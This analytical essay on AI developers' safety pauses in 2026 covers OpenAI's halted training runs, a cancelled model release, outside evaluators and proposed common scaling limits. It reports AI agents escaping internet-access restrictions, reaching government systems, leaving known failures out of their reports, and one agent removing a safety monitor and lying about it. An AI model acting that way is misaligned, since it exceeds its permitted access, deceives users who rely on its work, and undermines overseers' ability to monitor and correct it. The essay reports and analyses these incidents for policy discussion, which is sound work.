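Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it wrote that commercial success lets it study frontier models and influence policy and industry norms. On this view, a cautious company with no customers would have little influence on others.

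There is some evidence that one developer's commitments influence another's. Altman did not promise to admit outside evaluators to OpenAI until Anthropic had made the same promise, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It might never have signed them if a serious competitor had not gone first.

But competition has changed Anthropic too. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now relies more on publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports, and it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the behaviour of the leading team in *Racing to the Precipice*, which takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. Amodei thinks the leading American companies are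 usually within a few months of one another, so the lead that would justify a pause may seldom exist. If every leading company followed this rule and none had a significant lead, none would pause.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that when one careful company pauses alone, it mostly lets less careful ones take the lead. Anthropic can also do more than its policy requires. It told Axios that it had delayed a stage of pretraining to strengthen safety, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), and it temporarily suspended some of the tests that gave its models internet access. But if Anthropic decides not to pause next time, outsiders can no longer accuse it of breaking a promise.

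They also can't check how much safety research the sales pay for. Kahn reports that Anthropic did not allow METR to assess how the company divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic's argument depends heavily on that division, because a company that spent nearly all of its income on capabilities would be a poor example of the bet Anthropic describes.

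### The August pause

OpenAI's rules appear to have affected its work in August 2026. After deciding that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work involving the Astra models and kept a significant number of jobs on hold until they met the new standard. It paused some training for two weeks. Forkast described this as the first time a frontier developer had stopped its largest training effort over safety.

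That effort was a large reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. It was meant for future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, six days before releasing the first version, and continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

Research at OpenAI did not stop. In mid-August, around the time of the pause, the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since at least January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Some of these experiments may have been safety work, and many small experiments can use less computing power than one large run. OpenAI delayed particular runs that it considered dangerous, which gives up much less than stopping all development would.

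### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and on 25 September it announced a wider pause covering training, evaluation and any use of software tools by its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the company's second pause in three months.

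Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) lists other incidents from the weeks between the pauses. OpenAI's models had accessed four Australian government systems, published 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users and created almost a million encoded links. The company therefore had reasons for a wider pause besides one misconfigured training run.

The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The wider pause had lasted about six days, or 11 days counting from the incident that led to it.

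OpenAI later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. The company could still sell its existing models, so the immediate loss was mostly development time. Six days is a small part of even a two-month lead. But a company can't know at the start how long a pause will last, and OpenAI had announced this one without an end date.

Outsiders couldn't observe the training stop, so they had to rely on OpenAI's announcements and what its staff told journalists. The four organisations that signed agreements in November could make a future pause easier to check, because OpenAI has offered them access to some source code, partly trained models and monitoring systems. One of them, Goodfire, will focus on monitoring training runs.

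Another, Apollo Research, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, though Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused.

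The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the evaluators OpenAI chose but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz hopes this first phase will lead to the fuller access.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

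On 28 September, during the training pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI was also dissatisfied with how the model reported its work to users.

These faults don't fit neatly into the three kinds of ability in the Preparedness Framework. But after its sycophantic update in 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public case of the company doing something like that.

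Less than ten months earlier, OpenAI had responded to competition by moving faster. In December 2025, Altman reportedly declared a "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3, paused less important projects and moved staff to speed up development. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 later that month, as The Express Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 AI model after ‘code red’ to counter Google competition* describes. In September 2026, OpenAI faced competitors at least as strong and still gave up a release.

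Not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost OpenAI much less than a scandal could have. If OpenAI earns about $70 billion a year, as Axios reported from unnamed sources, it earned roughly $9.6 billion in the 50 days before the replacement came out. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised sales by 5% over that period, the company gave up about $480 million. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A scandal that reduced that valuation by 1% would have cost shareholders $12.5 billion, about 26 times as much as the lost sales.

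A delay can therefore be good business as well as good safety practice. The business case for OpenAI's cancellation would be weaker if large customers had moved to Anthropic and stayed there, or if investors had taken it as a sign that the company was falling behind.

### Always-on agents the next day

At its developer conference on 29 September, OpenAI introduced Dots, agents that carry out continuing tasks without waiting for new requests. It also released GPT-6.1 Sol, an upgrade to a less capable model, and a faster, more expensive service. CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) describes Dots as a competitor to Muse, Meta's personal agent, which had become very popular in the previous week, so OpenAI had a commercial reason not to wait.

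An always-on agent has more opportunities to exceed its instructions than a chatbot that answers one question at a time, and OpenAI had just withheld a model because it did not reliably stay within its instructions. The two decisions are compatible if the models behind Dots stay within their limits more reliably than GPT-6.1 Astra did. Altman avoided the concerns about the cancelled model in his speech. When asked about safety afterwards, he said the company was investing more in the safety, security and monitoring of agents.

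Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI applied the same standard to a released agent and a model it has kept to itself, because they can test only the agent.

### What the delay achieved

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented it as a model for the hardest professional projects, with better results at a lower cost. OpenAI claimed it had beaten Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work. The launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI had postponed its own listing until the following year.

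According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found the new model's alignment similar to that of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. But the new model was more likely to leave obstacles it knew about out of its reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under "Blocker Deception". For example, an agent might fail to connect to a customer's database, finish the rest of the job and not mention the failure, and the customer might then rely on an incomplete result.

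GPT-6 Astra is an imperfect standard for judging GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld because of two faults. In October, OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). This behavior is close to one of the two faults. The delay may still have helped, since GPT-6.1 Astra could have been much worse, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell because only OpenAI has both models.

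GPT-6.2 was also the first release that OpenAI rated High for AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches this level if it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer. OpenAI evidently considered its safeguards sufficient. In the same period, it cancelled one model because of the model's behavior and released another that was better at speeding up AI research, so it was holding back particular models while continuing development overall.

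### From Altman's remark to common limits

Altman criticised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, saying it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, he said on a podcast that AI development might have to slow down so that society could prepare.

He thought the hard part was slowing down without letting the largest companies shut out competitors or appear to collude. According to Inc. Russia, citing a TechCrunch report, OpenAI still opposed direct government regulation of AI models and wanted independent industry organisations to examine them. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had backed the 2026 open letter on controlling the pace of AI, and 1,178 employees of leading AI companies had signed it.

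OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, went further in September, writing in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but thought this would not be enough. He wanted companies' voluntary frameworks to become mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

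Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was defence. He expects people to need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents and invent new protections, and he wrote that defence would be a primary focus of OpenAI's deployment. This differs from the reason OpenAI gave in 2023. People can benefit from a repaired power grid without using the model that found its flaws, so the argument supports restricted access at least as well as wide release.

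Pachocki acknowledges a tension in the essay. OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he considers this the only way to remain at the frontier, but he doesn't think researchers collectively should greatly accelerate such work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats his call for slowdowns as odd from the research chief of the company "shipping fastest". His position makes sense if one company's restraint achieves little while its rivals continue. But then much depends on reaching an agreement, because without one each company will keep accelerating this research, which Pachocki thinks they shouldn't all do.

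Six days later, in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps toward such an agreement. Companies would admit outside evaluators, coordinate on the speed of progress, and then seek cooperation between countries. The order is sensible, because a company has little reason to slow down for an agreement if it can't tell whether the others are keeping to it. The waiting periods in his second essay are a more specific way to slow progress.

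Altman endorsed the first essay. A few days later, he said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI should not train or deploy models unless it could make a credible safety case for controlling, monitoring and aligning them. He called the Hugging Face attack the company's biggest single wake-up call.

On 22 November, two days after news that an unreleased Anthropic model had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, Pachocki suggested that developers decide when to stop by using common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not go past a limit until they reached a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

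Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that he did not name the first limit or a date for it. The Vanguard USA found no sign that any other developer had agreed. Altman backed the proposal and wanted developers to share methods for evaluating frontier models and to have people challenge the safety cases by the time the models are first used.

On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI also called for limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, and said these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. It argued that something vastly beyond human understanding might be beyond human control, even if developers had aligned it perfectly. OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

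### A new condition on iterative deployment

OpenAI could accept common limits on stronger models without abandoning iterative deployment. The company's statements of 2023 and 2025 already allowed for holding models back if the risks grew, and it kept releasing models throughout the autumn of 2026. Common limits could even help iterative deployment work, because the public and governments would have longer to learn from existing models before stronger ones arrived.

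In 2025, Brundage worried that anyone who wanted a delay would need overwhelming evidence of danger. Altman's rule of September 2026 instead requires the developer to make the case for going ahead. If researchers couldn't tell whether a model was hiding its aims, for example, OpenAI could release it under the approach Brundage feared, but under Altman's rule it would have to wait until the model was shown to be safe enough.

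Pachocki's new limits would also apply earlier, during development, while iterative deployment is mainly a rule about releasing finished models. This matters because the incidents in July and September both happened before any release.

Release matters less to OpenAI's latest proposal than it did to its 2023 argument. In 2023, OpenAI expected public use to supply much of the knowledge that people would need for the next step. The first milestone in the latest proposal concerns monitoring, which researchers can study using a model's training records and internal workings. A company could therefore stop at a common limit, release nothing, and still meet the milestone. Neither Pachocki's proposal nor the November essay sets a milestone for public preparation, but OpenAI could add one, such as a working regulator or repairs to critical software.

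For now, the condition is mostly a promise. Fortune quotes OpenAI's statement that people at the company still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Those people sometimes chose to wait in 2026, but nothing in the common-limits proposal yet requires them to do so in 2027, when Pachocki thinks progress could become much faster.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Sceptics explain the change more simply, by arguing that leading companies benefit from rules their competitors can't meet. If preparing a safety case cost $50 million, for example, it would take less than 0.1% of annual revenue at a company with $70 billion in revenue but half at one with $100 million, so the larger company could sincerely support the rule and still profit from it.

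The objection is weaker if the rules cover only frontier models, since a company with sales of $100 million is unlikely to be training one. It is stronger for open-weight developers, which may struggle to show that their safeguards will last. After the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's strategic foresight work, said that such models could undermine the leading laboratories' business. Inc. Russia reports that this made it harder to separate safety arguments from commercial ones. Altman accepted that some people might be using real risks, knowingly or not, to argue for concentrating control in a few companies.

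The type of rule also affects which developer benefits. Suppose the leading developer is at level 10 on some ability scale, its closest rival is at level 7, and both gain one level a month, so the rival is three months behind. A speed limit that halves their progress keeps the gap at three levels but puts the rival six months behind. If the developers instead agree to stop at level 12, the leader gets there in two months and the rival catches up three months later.

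A company that believes it is ahead has a commercial reason to prefer a speed limit, while one that believes it is behind has a reason to prefer a ceiling. Amodei's waiting periods are a kind of speed limit, and Pachocki's common limits are ceilings. Neither man's motives can be inferred from his proposal, and both proposals would slow development if everyone complied. But a regulator choosing between them should know that each would help some companies more than others.

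Commercial interest doesn't make a warning false. Publishing its perplexity figures is modest evidence of OpenAI's good faith, since Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. OpenAI would provide stronger evidence if it accepted a specific limit that stopped its next model while a rival was still free to continue, and let outside evaluators confirm that it had stopped.
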